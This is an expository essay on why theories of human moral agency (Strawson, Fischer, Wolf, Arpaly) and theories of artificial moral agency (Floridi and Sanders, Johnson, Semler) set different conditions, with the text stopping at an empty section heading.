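# Why accounts of artificial and human moral agency rest on different motivations

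## Moral agents and the two debates about them

A moral agent is an entity whose actions can be morally right or wrong and which, on most accounts, can be responsible for them. The standard example is an ordinary adult human. Philosophers have long asked what makes adults moral agents, mainly because they wanted to know when blame and punishment are fair, what excuses people, and whether anyone has the free will that blame seems to require. A newer debate, among computer scientists and engineers as well as philosophers, is about whether a machine could also be a moral agent. Participants in the two debates often disagree widely about what moral agency requires, and much of that disagreement comes from their different reasons for wanting a theory of it.

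An old man in a hospital corridor could be knocked over by a porter who shoves him aside in a hurry, a visitor's dog that has slipped its lead, or a delivery cart whose program misclassified him as empty floor. If he breaks his hip, the porter, dog or cart is causally responsible, because it brought about the fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from moral responsibility, which depends on whether a person stands in the right relation to her actions and their consequences to be held accountable for them. Only the porter plainly stands in that relation. Few people would say that the dog did wrong, though its owner may have, and after an accident with a cart people look for a programmer, a manufacturer or a hospital manager to hold accountable.

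The porter could see that the man was frail, could take this as a reason to slow down, and could have slowed down because of it. The dog could do none of that, although it did act. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma counts both people and dogs as agents because both perform acts, but holds that only people deliberate on reasons. He does not count trees as agents, because a tree grows leaves without performing any act that brings them about.

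The cart is harder to classify. It has sensors and steers round obstacles. Its designers may even have given human bodies special weight in its route planning, so that when it works well it behaves much as the porter should have. People disagree about whether the cart is then responding to a reason or only running a mechanism that tracks what its designers took to be reasons.

### What "moral agent" can mean

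An agent is anything that can act. A moral agent must be an agent, but not every agent is a moral agent. The dog, for example, can act but is not a moral agent. A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong. The old man is a moral patient and, on many views, so is the dog. In *Moral agents*, Haksar (1998) calls those to whom others owe consideration for their own sakes "moral recipients", and he describes how moral theories disagree about them. Kantians hold that only persons are moral agents or recipients, and that cruelty to animals is wrong because it may indirectly harm persons. Utilitarians extend consideration to all sentient beings, so they recognise many recipients that are not moral agents. Haksar doubts that there could be moral agents who are not recipients, unless "moral agency" is used in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations. A cart that feels nothing would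 be such a case if someone called it a moral agent.

Two further words describe what follows when a moral agent does something wrong. Attributability means that the moral quality of the action belongs to the agent: the shove was callous, and so, in shoving, was the porter. Accountability means that the agent is open to demands for an answer, to blame or to sanction. The two usually go together, but they need not. Someone who wastes a great talent may act badly, and the failing is his own, yet he has wronged nobody else and perhaps nobody has the standing to call him to account. (Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, two central figures in the debate about machines, use "accountable" more weakly, for being the source of a good or bad action.)

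Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) uses the standard definition, on which a mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. She distinguishes this from access consciousness, which a state has when its contents are available to memory, reasoning and other mental systems. A being with only access consciousness might scream and pull its hand off a hot stove without feeling any pain. Semler takes it as obvious that moral agents need access consciousness, and the dispute is over whether they also need phenomenal consciousness.

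A definition of moral agency can pick out many different things. Semler quotes Haksar's definition of moral agents as "those expected to meet the demands of morality". Haksar adds that they are accountable, subject to duties and obligations, and open to praise and blame. Semler points out that something might have some of these features without the others, and that Haksar leaves open whether a moral agent needs all of them. Haksar's own example helps to show this. He observes that people tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and may even punish it if the punishment does some good, but they do not think that it deserves to suffer for what it did.

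The philosopher Gary Watson, whom Semler also quotes, writes that moral agents "can, to a significant extent, act effectively and competently in moral matters". He also describes them as autonomous and accountable, but Semler finds it unclear whether he means these as parts of moral agency or only as requirements for becoming competent. If competence alone is enough, a well-made cart might have a little moral agency, because it gives way to stretchers and slows down near frail patients more reliably than the porter does, whether or not it makes sense to blame it. By contrast, Semler suggests that some psychopaths may understand moral concepts and apply them correctly, yet choose not to act on them or lack the motivation to do so. Such a person handles moral matters badly but may be fully open to blame.

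Semler lists eight related ideas that the phrase can express, including having moral obligations, being praiseworthy or blameworthy, acting competently, and being answerable to others. She defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, meaning an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing language models in human terms, also combines acting for moral reasons with bearing responsibility. Combining the two is reasonable but optional, and an author interested in only one of them will count different entities as moral agents.

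### The debate about machines

*A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020), a critical survey of the debate, credits the term "artificial moral agent" to *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*, which Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published in a journal of artificial intelligence in 2000. In an interview, *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), Allen said he was a philosopher of science and mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition and had taken several graduate courses in computer science. Because he was not an ethicist, he asked Varner, a colleague who was, to join him. Allen began with the technical question of whether ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could run as computations. One can work on that question without deciding whether a machine would deserve blame for its mistakes.

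The term has since broadened considerably. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that several authors use it in a less demanding sense borrowed from software engineering, where programmers call many programs "agents" and nobody takes this to raise questions of rights or responsibility. He cites James Moor's 2006 classification, which applies the word "agent" to four kinds of thing that have very little else in common. It runs from "ethical impact agents", such as a robot jockey, through safe autopilots and programs that calculate utility by formal methods, to "full ethical agents", such as the average adult.

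Behdadi and Munthe find two rival views at the centre of the debate. On the standard view, a moral agent must be rational, must have free will or autonomy, and must be phenomenally conscious. Deborah Johnson, its main defender in the debate about machines, argues that computers cannot qualify because they lack the internal mental states that would make their behaviour action. On the functionalist view, suitable behaviour and interaction suffice, so that what defenders of the standard view treat as mere signs of the important capacities is all that moral agency requires. Floridi and Sanders gave this view its clearest statement in 2004, with conditions that mention no mental states. (The name has nothing to do with functionalism as a theory of the mind.)

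Haksar gives a Kantian reason, based on effort, for thinking that moral agency requires consciousness. A person's struggle with a mathematical problem can be heroic, but to see this we have to think of the person's inner life. If a computer solves the same problem, however ingeniously, there is nothing heroic about it. Kantians think that moral effort, the struggle between duty and temptation, also makes sense only in terms of an inner life. A functionalist can reply that temptation and overcoming it are patterns of behaviour, and Haksar mentions an analysis of that sort.

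The division into two camps is only approximate. Semler departs from the standard view by rejecting the consciousness requirement, but she still requires intentional action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. She also distances herself from Floridi and Sanders, whose account she calls highly revisionary. Behdadi and Munthe doubt that the standard and functionalist views conflict as much as their defenders suppose. They suspect that participants in the debate use several concepts of moral agency, often without explaining which one they mean, and they would rather drop the search for its conditions.

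In a footnote, they remark that the major figures in the general philosophical debates on moral agency and responsibility are mostly absent from the debate about machines. They think the history of the machine debate probably explains this. It seems to have begun largely as a place to apply philosophical theory and for computer scientists and engineers to ponder philosophical questions, and it became practical over the following two decades as autonomous systems spread through transport, healthcare, finance and the military. They offer no count of names or citations, so the remark is best read as the impression of two people who had surveyed the literature. Another of their findings does support it. Writers on artificial moral agency often appeal to free will, yet most of them pass over the central dispute in the free will literature, whether free will is compatible with determinism. Semler's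 article is a sign that the two debates can move closer together, since she draws on Watson, T. M. Scanlon, Nomy Arpaly and Michael McKenna, all of whom write about human reasons or responsibility.

### Motivation, constraint and condition

Two theories of moral agency may differ in their purpose, in the constraints they were meant to satisfy, or in the conditions an entity must meet to count as a moral agent. These differences are easy to mistake for one another.

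The motivation of a theory is the problem its author wants it to solve. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) are unusually open about theirs in *Why Machine Ethics?*. They describe moral agency as a well-developed philosophical category that supplies criteria for holding humans responsible for their actions, then set that purpose aside. They see the engineering problem as getting artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents. A machine that ignorantly causes harm may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, they concede, but that does little to protect the people it might hurt. Although they disagreed with one another about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, they agreed that one could work on making machines behave acceptably without settling the question.

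A constraint is something a theory must accommodate to succeed, such as a settled case or an existing practice. Most philosophers would reject a theory of moral agency on which no healthy adult was a moral agent, or on which a two-year-old was as much to blame as her parents. According to Behdadi and Munthe, functionalists typically assume that a good theory should preserve both the idea that human beings may be moral agents and people's existing practice of ascribing agency to one another. A constraint in one debate can be an open question in the other. Participants in the debate about machines generally assume that humans have free will, while many philosophers of human agency are still arguing about whether they do.

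A condition is what an entity must satisfy, according to a theory, to be a moral agent. Examples are rationality, consciousness, and the ability to interact with one's surroundings.

The motivation for an account of moral agency and the conditions it sets can vary separately. Allen and colleagues want an autonomous system to be aware of the possible harmful consequences of its actions and to choose accordingly, because they want fewer people to get hurt. Semler wants to know what it takes to be a responsible agent, but she sets a very similar condition, sensitivity to ethical considerations, and supports it by citing Wallach and Allen's book about building moral machines. Semler and the defenders of the standard view share a concern with responsibility but set different conditions regarding consciousness. A difference in conditions therefore does not prove a difference in purpose, and one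 has to look at what the author was trying to achieve.

Still, looser conditions for machines are common. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argues that a robot can be a real moral agent without being a person. He requires, among other things, that the robot have significant autonomy from its programmers and operators, and that people can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) is about language models, which are programs trained on large bodies of text to produce more of it. It goes further by setting aside whether such systems are moral agents in any deep sense and asking what they should be able to do before anyone uses them where moral matters are at stake. Its standard does not require genuine moral understanding, only reliable behaviour close to that of a human moral agent, including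 responsiveness to morally relevant factors, openness to revision, and explanations that satisfy the people concerned.

But many writers, including Johnson and Himma, hold machines to demanding conditions. Himma requires a moral agent to be able to deliberate about what it ought to do. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies demanding conditions to current language models. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that takes on commitments and attributes its actions to itself, and that its thoughts must be about things in their own right. A road sign has meaning only because people gave it one, and Keshet thinks the apparent meaning in a model's output is borrowed in much the same way. He also denies that the random element in how a model picks its next word is a kind of choice. Keshet's conditions would exclude systems that might pass the test in *Black Box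 Deployed*, but a hospital could accept both the conditions and the test. It could approve a model for use on the wards while denying that the model could ever be to blame.

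## What theories of human moral agency have to explain

People who live and work together resent one another, make excuses and sometimes send one another to prison, so they cannot easily put blame aside. Most philosophers of human moral agency start by trying to make sense of these practices. Their theories have to fit the cases where people already agree about blame, and explain why excuses work and what makes a person deserve blame or punishment. These philosophers also have to take a position on determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including what people choose. Each of these constraints pushes them towards particular conditions for moral agency.

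### Adults, infants and children

A theory has to count ordinary adults as moral agents and exclude newborn babies, so its conditions can be neither too strict nor too loose. The ability to act is not enough, because a toddler can throw a cup on purpose. Semler holds that toddlers act but are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness, so she makes having moral concepts a condition. She requires only some sense of what morality covers, since few adults could state a correct moral theory.

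Older children are a harder case, because an eight-year-old knows that hitting is wrong and can often say why, yet his parents punish him partly to teach him. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture that still shapes debate about human responsibility, the philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that punishing a child is both like and unlike punishing an adult. The child is increasingly able to hold moral attitudes and to be a fair object of them, but is not yet fully able to do either. Strawson compared the process to rehearsals that gradually turn into real performances. This gradual change is hard to reconcile with the view that moral agency is all or nothing, because no particular age seems like the right place to draw the line. It is easier to explain if moral agency depends on things people have in degrees, such as self-control or a grasp of moral concepts.

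Some of the cases that philosophers treat as settled are less certain than that of the infant. According to *Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies* (2025), philosophers have typically framed disability as a problem or limiting case for responsibility, and have described neurological disability, including madness and addiction, as the full or partial absence of responsibility. That description matters because judgements of responsibility help determine who goes to prison and who goes into inpatient treatment. An author who assumes that a whole diagnostic group falls outside moral agency, and then looks for a condition that the group fails, may only be giving a theoretical justification for an old habit of excluding that group.

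### Excuses and exemptions

A porter knocks over an old man in a corridor. The old man might stop resenting the porter if the porter says he was pushed, or if a colleague explains that the porter has been severely deluded for months. The two explanations would end the resentment for different reasons, and Strawson based his account on that difference.

He started with what he called reactive attitudes, the feelings that people have towards one another as participants in a relationship, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt feelings. Indignation is resentment felt on someone else's behalf. These attitudes respond to the goodwill or ill will that people show, not only to the amount of harm they do. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt much more.

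One group of pleas, which philosophers now call excuses, removes resentment by showing that the injury did not express ill will. Examples are "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". We still see the porter as a responsible person and expect him to have some regard for frail patients, but the plea gives us reason to think he may have had it.

Other pleas lead people to withdraw the expectation itself. Strawson's examples include "He's only a child", "He's a hopeless schizophrenic" (the language is of its time) and "That's purely compulsive behaviour on his part". Philosophers call these pleas exemptions because they rule out resenting the person, not just resenting the one action. Strawson also briefly mentioned people who were temporarily not themselves, such as someone under great strain or acting on a hypnotist's suggestion.

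We tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards an exempt person. We see him as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. We may pity or fear him, and we may feel some kinds of love for him, but we do not resent him. Strawson remarked that one can fight or negotiate with such a person but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. People can also take this attitude towards a normal adult for a time, as a matter of policy, out of curiosity, or because they are tired of being involved. Taking the objective attitude towards someone therefore does not show that he is exempt.

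A theory of moral agency has to say what exempt people lack. Strawson wrote of people whose picture of the world is an insane delusion, people whose behaviour makes sense only in terms of unconscious purposes, and people with no moral sense, by which he meant that they never feel guilt, remorse or obligation. Reversing these descriptions gives a list of conditions. A moral agent would be in touch with reality, act on purposes that it is aware of, and be able to feel bound by moral demands. Strawson did not offer this as a definition, and he thought that people's attitudes to one another needed no theoretical justification. Still, starting from exemptions in this way leads to conditions about the agent's inner life.

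### Desert and determinism

A theory can explain excuses without mentioning desert. Some philosophers in Strawson's day, such as P. H. Nowell-Smith, whom he cited, held that people are right to blame and punish because doing so regulates behaviour in desirable ways. On their view, excuses work because there is nothing to gain by condemning someone who slipped or was pushed. Strawson called these philosophers optimists because they thought blame would still be justified if determinism were true.

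His pessimists replied that punishment is just only if the person really deserves it. Desert requires guilt, guilt requires responsibility, and responsibility requires a kind of freedom that determinism would rule out. A pessimist therefore sets a strong condition for moral agency, such as the power to choose differently given exactly the same past.

Strawson agreed with the pessimists that usefulness is "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as people understand it, but he thought they were wrong about how to supply what was missing. If a court jails an innocent man whom everyone believes to be guilty, the sentence may deter other people, but he does not deserve it. Strawson traced desert to the reactive attitudes. To be indignant with an offender is to treat him as a member of the moral community who has ignored its demands, and a readiness to see him punished goes with that indignation.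 An offender who feels guilty may share this readiness and accept the punishment as deserved.

Strawson then argued that determinism could not excuse or exempt everyone. Its truth would not imply that nobody knows what they are doing or that every harm is an accident. Nor would it imply that everyone is deluded or childish, and Strawson added that not everyone can be abnormal. He found it grotesque to suppose that causes determine a young child's behaviour but gradually stop doing so as the child grows up. People stop resenting the deluded and the very young because ordinary relationships with them are impossible, not because of a belief in determinism.

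Strawson also thought that human beings could not give up the reactive attitudes entirely, whatever a theory told them. Philosophers disagree about how much of his case depends on this. According to *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Pamela Hieronymi's 2020 book on the lecture, readers often take his central argument to be a claim about psychological capacities, while others take it to be the conceptual point that nobody can challenge a whole practice using notions that the practice itself constitutes. The psychological version looks weak on its own, because people may be unable to stop resenting one another even if nobody deserves resentment. Strawson also replied that if we did have the choice, we could make it rationally only by weighing the gains and losses to human life. But a pessimist who thinks desert is a matter of fairness to the offender will not be satisfied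 to hear that the practice enriches everyone else's life.

### Responding to reasons

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer wants a theory of moral agency that is compatible with determinism. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) writes that our status as responsible agents should not "hang on a thread". If physicists announced that the fundamental laws of nature fix what happens with a probability of 100 per cent, and not 99 per cent as they had believed, he would not stop regarding himself and his neighbours as responsible, and he would not want a theory that implied he should. He adds that wanting a theory to have this feature is no evidence that the theory is true.

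Fischer therefore looked for a kind of control that people could have even if determinism were true. In one example, a driver steers to the right, and the car goes right because he steers it that way. Unknown to him, the steering has a fault, and if he had tried to turn left, the car would have gone right anyway. The driver has what Fischer calls guidance control, because he guides the car in the normal way. He lacks regulative control, which would include the power to make it go somewhere else. Fischer thinks guidance control is enough for responsibility.

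A critic can object that the driver could at least have tried to turn left. Harry Frankfurt's famous 1969 cases offer an answer. In these cases, a person decides for his own reasons to do something wrong, while an onlooker stands ready to interfere with his brain if he shows any inclination to choose otherwise. He shows none, and the onlooker does nothing. Fischer finds it very plausible that the man is responsible, although he had no meaningful alternative. On this view, we should ask how the action actually came about.

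Fischer and Mark Ravizza worked out what guidance control consists of. Their test starts with the process that led to the action, which they call the mechanism. The porter's shove might have come from ordinary practical reasoning, from a muscle spasm or from someone electrically stimulating his brain. We hold that mechanism fixed and imagine other situations in which he would have had good reason not to shove. In each, we ask whether he would have recognised the reason (receptivity) and whether he would have acted on it (reactivity).

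It is difficult to say how many sufficient reasons an agent must be able to recognise and act on to be responsible. If he had to respond to all of them, nobody would be responsible for doing what he knew he should not do, which describes a great deal of ordinary wrongdoing. If responding to one reason in one imaginary situation were enough, the test would be too easy. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* includes the case of a shoplifter who passes this weaker test, because some reason would have stopped him, but who does not strike people as responsible on that basis. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns. A porter who saw crutches as a reason to slow down, but not a wheelchair or a white stick, would present the same problem, because he would respond to a reason without seeming to understand it.

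Their solution, moderate reasons-responsiveness, requires more receptivity than reactivity. The agent must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular and intelligible pattern. But there need be only one possible situation in which he would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. This fits how people usually blame each other. We expect a wrongdoer to have been able to see what was wrong, and we do not excuse him just because he seldom acts on what he sees.

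*Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) reports the philosopher Alfred Mele's objection that this is too little reactivity. Suppose our porter is so terrified of being late that only a fire alarm would make him stop. He can clearly see that the old man is frail, and there is one reason he would act on, so he seems to satisfy the condition. Yet many people would regard his terror as at least a partial excuse. Fischer and Ravizza maintained that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any. That is hard to believe in the porter's case, since the alarm may stop him only because it frightens him more than being late does.

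Fischer adds that the mechanism must be the agent's own, which excludes people whose reasoning someone else has secretly manipulated. He makes ownership depend partly on the agent's beliefs. The account excuses infants, because they do not recognise moral reasons, and a man who was pushed, because his own reasoning did not produce the movement. It also allows people to be responsible even if determinism is true. It is less clear whether the account can explain desert. Fischer leaves open whether being responsible means being a fair target of reactive attitudes, being open to moral judgements, or owing people an explanation. Some critics think that moderate reasons-responsiveness could justify the milder of these responses but not punishing someone because he deserves to suffer.

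### The dictator's son

Other philosophers, including Frankfurt and Gary Watson, have explained responsibility by the relation between a person's actions and her deeper self. On Watson's version, a person acts freely when her values control her desires and her desires control what she does. This explains why a kleptomaniac is not free, because she steals from a desire she does not endorse. It also explains why young children are not free, since they do not yet have a settled self of the right kind.

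Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, argued that such views leave something out. She asks us to imagine JoJo, the favourite son of an evil and sadistic dictator. His father gives him a special education and lets him watch the daily work of government, and JoJo grows up admiring him and sharing his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and if he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers with an emphatic yes. In *Wolf on Freedom*, a teaching handout, Sider summarises Wolf's argument as being that the deeper-self view is false because it implies that JoJo acts freely, and he does not.

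Wolf supports the second premise by pointing to JoJo's childhood. She doubts that anybody with such an upbringing could have become anything but the twisted person he is. This might suggest that he lacks control over his deepest values. But if responsibility required such control, no one would be responsible. When I examine the values my parents gave me, the self that does the examining is also partly their work. If I had to control that self as well, I would eventually have to create myself.

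Wolf suggests that a responsible person may need to be a certain way, whether or not it was up to her to become so, rather than to have more control. The condition Wolf adds is sanity, which she models on the M'Naghten rule of English criminal law. A sane person can know what she is doing and whether it is right or wrong. JoJo knows the facts about his prisons, but his upbringing has left him unable to see that what happens there is wrong. Wolf applies the same reasoning to slaveowners in the 1850s and Nazis in the 1930s, whom she thinks we hold less than fully responsible because their societies strongly encouraged what they did.

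Sider points out an odd consequence of Wolf's condition. A child whose parents drill her in good values has no more choice about them than JoJo had about his, yet she counts as free and he does not, only because her parents were right. Wolf accepts this asymmetry. It follows if responsibility depends on the ability to recognise what is right, but it means that nobody can apply Wolf's condition without already having views about morality. Fischer's requirement that agents be receptive to moral reasons is less demanding, because an agent may recognise some moral reasons and still be mistaken about many others.

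Her starting point is also open to doubt. She presents the judgement that JoJo is not responsible as one people make before they have any theory. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010), by David Faraci and David Shoemaker, cites experimental data on people's judgements that do not seem to support her. This weakens the claim that any good theory must excuse JoJo. Her argument about control does not depend on how people judge him, since nobody chooses the self they begin with.

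### Psychopathy

JoJo is fictional, and we can suppose that a different father would have made him a different man. Psychopathy, however, is a real condition, which psychologists associate with callousness, manipulation and a lack of guilt. A person with it may have no delusions, plan carefully and be able to say which actions other people call wrong. If such a man defrauds a pensioner, she resents him, and it seems odd to tell her she is mistaken about what kind of being he is. Yet he seems very like the person with no moral sense whom Strawson placed outside the moral community.

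A philosopher who wants to exempt him needs a condition that he fails and ordinary adults meet. He knows the rules, so the condition has to require more than that knowledge. It might require that a moral agent be capable of guilt or of concern for others, or that he understand moral reasons as more than rules that other people enforce. A philosopher who thinks the pensioner's resentment is fair will return to a weaker condition. On this view, it is enough that he knew what he was doing to her and did not care, because his indifference is what she resents.

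Reasons-responsiveness does not settle the dispute. If, as Semler suggests, some psychopaths understand moral concepts but lack the motivation to act on them, they would be receptive to moral reasons and would need very little reactivity to qualify as reasons-responsive. But a psychopath might instead use moral words only to report what other people consider right or wrong, without seeing why anyone should care about it, in which case he is not receptive to moral reasons. Psychologists can help find out which description fits which people, but they cannot tell us whether someone who fits the second deserves blame.

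Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), presents the controversy as a modern form of the old disagreement between followers of Kant, who base moral agency on reason, and followers of Hume, who base it on feeling. She notes that philosophers discuss autistic people in the same debate because, like psychopaths, they are said to have deficits in empathy. If psychopaths are exempt because they lack empathy, many autistic people would seem to be exempt too, although they often care a great deal about doing right. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that autistic people's moral thinking supports Kant's side. A follower of Hume can answer that empathy includes both reading other people's feelings and caring about them, and that autistic people have trouble mainly with the first. The reply has some force, but it also shows how a condition meant to exclude one group can accidentally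 exclude another.

### Theories that ask for less

Most of the considerations so far favour adding conditions, but Nomy Arpaly's work shows that a theory about human beings need not be demanding. *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) sets out her theory of moral worth, which concerns how much praise or blame a person deserves for an action, and why people can deserve different amounts for the same action. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Huck has no principle to appeal to and expects to feel bad about helping. Arpaly thinks he deserves praise all the same, because he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes the action right.

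Huck does not endorse his action on reflection, as people acting from the deeper self are often supposed to do, and he does not deliberate his way to the right conclusion. If Arpaly is right, a person can respond to moral reasons without knowing that they are moral reasons, so conditions that require reflection or correct moral belief are too strong. She still has the usual motivation of explaining praise and blame. Huck's reason for helping Jim also matters in her account, since someone who did the same thing for a reward would earn no praise. As Semler points out, Arpaly is concerned more with the worth of particular actions than with which entities can have moral worth at all, so deriving a theory of moral agency from her account takes some extra work.

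Instrumentalists depart from the strict picture by justifying blame through its effects. The simplest version, which Strawson attributed to his optimists, suggests that the condition for being a fair target of blame is that blame will influence what the target does. This gives the wrong answer in cases that most philosophers regard as settled. The condition is too low, since a dog that learns from a scolding would meet it, and so would a toddler. It can also be too strict, since there may be nothing to gain from blaming a dying man for a murder he committed long ago.

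Manuel Vargas, whose *Building Better Beings* (2013) is the leading recent defence of the approach, avoids much of this by using the effects to justify the whole practice of holding people responsible, rather than each act of blame. He argues that the practice is justified because it helps people become better at recognising and acting on moral considerations. Within the practice, we judge an individual by whether she had that ability and how she used it, without calculating what good it would do to blame her. The murderer on his deathbed is therefore still to blame, and the dog is not. Vargas's condition for responsibility looks much like Fischer's, but his reason for it is different.

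McGeer (2014) reads Strawson's lecture as containing an openly consequentialist defence of responsibility, alongside its appeals to human nature and everyday practice, although the lecture may seem to oppose such defences. Strawson did say that people have some belief in the usefulness of punishment and would not accept punishments they knew to be wholly useless. But he also wrote that the general framework of human attitudes neither calls for nor permits a justification from outside, which is difficult to combine with the idea that good consequences justify the framework as a whole.

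Theories of human moral agency are therefore not always more demanding than theories of artificial agency. Himma requires a machine to deliberate about what it ought to do before it counts as a moral agent, which is more than Huck Finn does on the raft and far more than the simplest instrumentalist requires of anyone. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that philosophers who want to know whether a person deserves to suffer for what he did usually need conditions about what he understood and how he came to act. Without those conditions, the punishment would be unfair. Philosophers who mainly want blame to improve conduct can ask for less, and some do so even when writing only about human beings.

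## Accounting for harm that no person is to blame for

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders wanted to identify the sources of good and evil, so that people could deal with a source of evil even when nobody was at fault. They were not mainly interested in blame, either as something people deserve or as a way of improving them.

Floridi and Sanders began by complaining that ethics had become lopsided. Many moral philosophers, including Kant, had assumed that moral agents and moral patients are the same beings. From the 1960s, environmental philosophers extended the class of patients to include animals and other parts of the natural world, but few people reconsidered the class of agents. Some writers on business ethics counted companies and governments as agents, but only on the understanding that a company's actions are really the actions of the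 people in it. Floridi and Sanders thought this left individual people responsible for more and more of what goes wrong.

The imbalance is a weak argument by itself, since there may be more things that can suffer harm than things that can do wrong. Floridi and Sanders have a better argument, based on how people make software. A team writes a program to somebody else's specification, using bought components of uncertain origin. Managers decide how much testing to pay for, other engineers maintain the program for years, and it may interact with other programs in ways nobody foresaw. If it then injures someone, there may be no individual whose contribution was large or careless enough to account for the injury. Floridi and Sanders thought that people tend to keep searching for a culprit in such cases, and may settle on one unfairly because they feel there has to be one.

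### Levels of abstraction

On their view, whether something is an agent depends on which of its features we are considering. They imagine overhearing three people discuss an object that none of them names. A collector mentions its anti-theft device and single previous owner, a hobbyist notes that the engine is not the original one, and an economist talks about fuel consumption and the price of spare parts. The three are probably discussing a car, and each describes it by the features that matter to them.

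Floridi and Sanders call each such set of features a level of abstraction. More exactly, a level of abstraction is any finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed range of possible values and a statement of what it represents. A patient in a hospital corridor might describe a delivery cart by its position, its speed and whether it stops for people. The technician who services it would add battery voltage, sensor readings and the program. Floridi and Sanders deny that all levels are equally good. People can compare them by how informative they are, or by how well they serve the purpose of the description.

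At any level, the thing under observation has a state, given by the current values of the observables, and changes by moving from one state to another. Because even an earthquake changes its surroundings, Floridi and Sanders require an agent to meet three further conditions. It must be interactive, meaning that it and its environment act on each other. It must be autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without responding directly to something outside it. It must also be adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it moves between states, so that it appears to learn from experience. Autonomy in this sense has little to do with governing one's life by principles one accepts, and even a cart that leaves its charging dock when an internal timer runs out has some of it.

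The main illustration is Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of about 300 positions, filled with coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. To move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead for each move it made. After a draw the operator doubles those beads, and after a win quadruples them. Bad moves gradually disappear, and eventually Menace never loses.

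Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and choose moves unpredictably, but cannot see it learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at that level Menace is adaptable and therefore an agent. Someone who opens the boxes and counts the beads sees that the learning is a fixed procedure for updating the contents of matchboxes, so at that level Menace is no longer an agent. Floridi and Sanders thought the tournament level was the right one for most commercial software, because users cannot read the code.

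It is odd that a thing should stop being an agent when someone looks inside it and learns how it works. This is less odd if we call it an agent to help people who have to deal with it from outside, as patients have to deal with the cart. It is more odd if we want to know whether the thing deserves anything, because what a person deserves does not depend on how much an observer knows about her nervous system.

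### H and W

Suppose we watch two entities, H and W, in a hospital through a security camera. Each notices when a patient is in a bed and records facts about her health, so each is interactive. Each also makes decisions of its own, such as changing the room's temperature, and revises its procedures based on which treatments have worked. H and W are therefore both agents, but nothing yet shows that they are moral agents.

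Floridi and Sanders call an action morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of such an action. In their example, agent H kills the patient and agent W cures her. Each was responding to new information, could have acted differently, and was not merely following fixed instructions. Both are moral agents by this definition. Floridi and Sanders then reveal that one is human and the other is a machine, and ask whether the reader can tell which. If not, they say, the reader must agree that the class of moral agents includes machines.

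The example proves less than this. Scales can't distinguish between two different objects of the same weight, because weight is all they measure. Floridi and Sanders need some reason to think that their camera records everything that matters to moral agency, and whether it does depends on what we want to find out. The recording may be enough to find out what killed the patient and how to prevent another death, but not whether H is a murderer, because H may have given the wrong drug after someone switched the labels.

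Floridi and Sanders considered four conditions that a critic might add to exclude the machine. The first was having goals. They had no objection to adding it, but machines can pursue goals too, so it would not distinguish H from W. The second was having intentional states, such as wanting to do something or knowing that one is doing it. They doubted that anyone could check for these, and thought they mattered only later, when we already know the source of a harm and want to know whether it is also responsible. The third was freedom. They thought it was enough that an agent could have acted differently if it had chosen differently, and that it could have chosen differently because it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. They were glad to avoid the dispute about determinism, which Strawson and Fischer could not avoid because they were writing about blame.

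The objection Floridi and Sanders take most seriously is that machines cannot be responsible for anything. They agree that scolding a program would be ridiculous, but they think the critic wrongly assumes that all moral assessment is about responsibility. Parents tell small children that they have done wrong long before the children are responsible for what they do. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother after doing his best to avoid both. Floridi and Sanders say he was accountable for these evils because he was their source, but not responsible for them, because responsibility also requires the right intentional states.

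This explains why Floridi and Sanders's account includes so few of the conditions found in theories of human agency. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled it. Floridi and Sanders can accept her ignorance as an excuse, as Strawson would, and still count her as a source of the harm. They also don't need to ask whether an agent could see that its action was wrong, whether it can feel guilt or whether its values are its own, because philosophers require these conditions to make blame fair. But children and Oedipus are weak evidence that a machine can be a moral agent. We correct a child partly because she is becoming a responsible person, and the story of Oedipus is tragic because he understands what he has done. A critic could say that both cases are morally interesting because of capacities that the machine in the hospital may never have.

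### Thresholds in place of guilt

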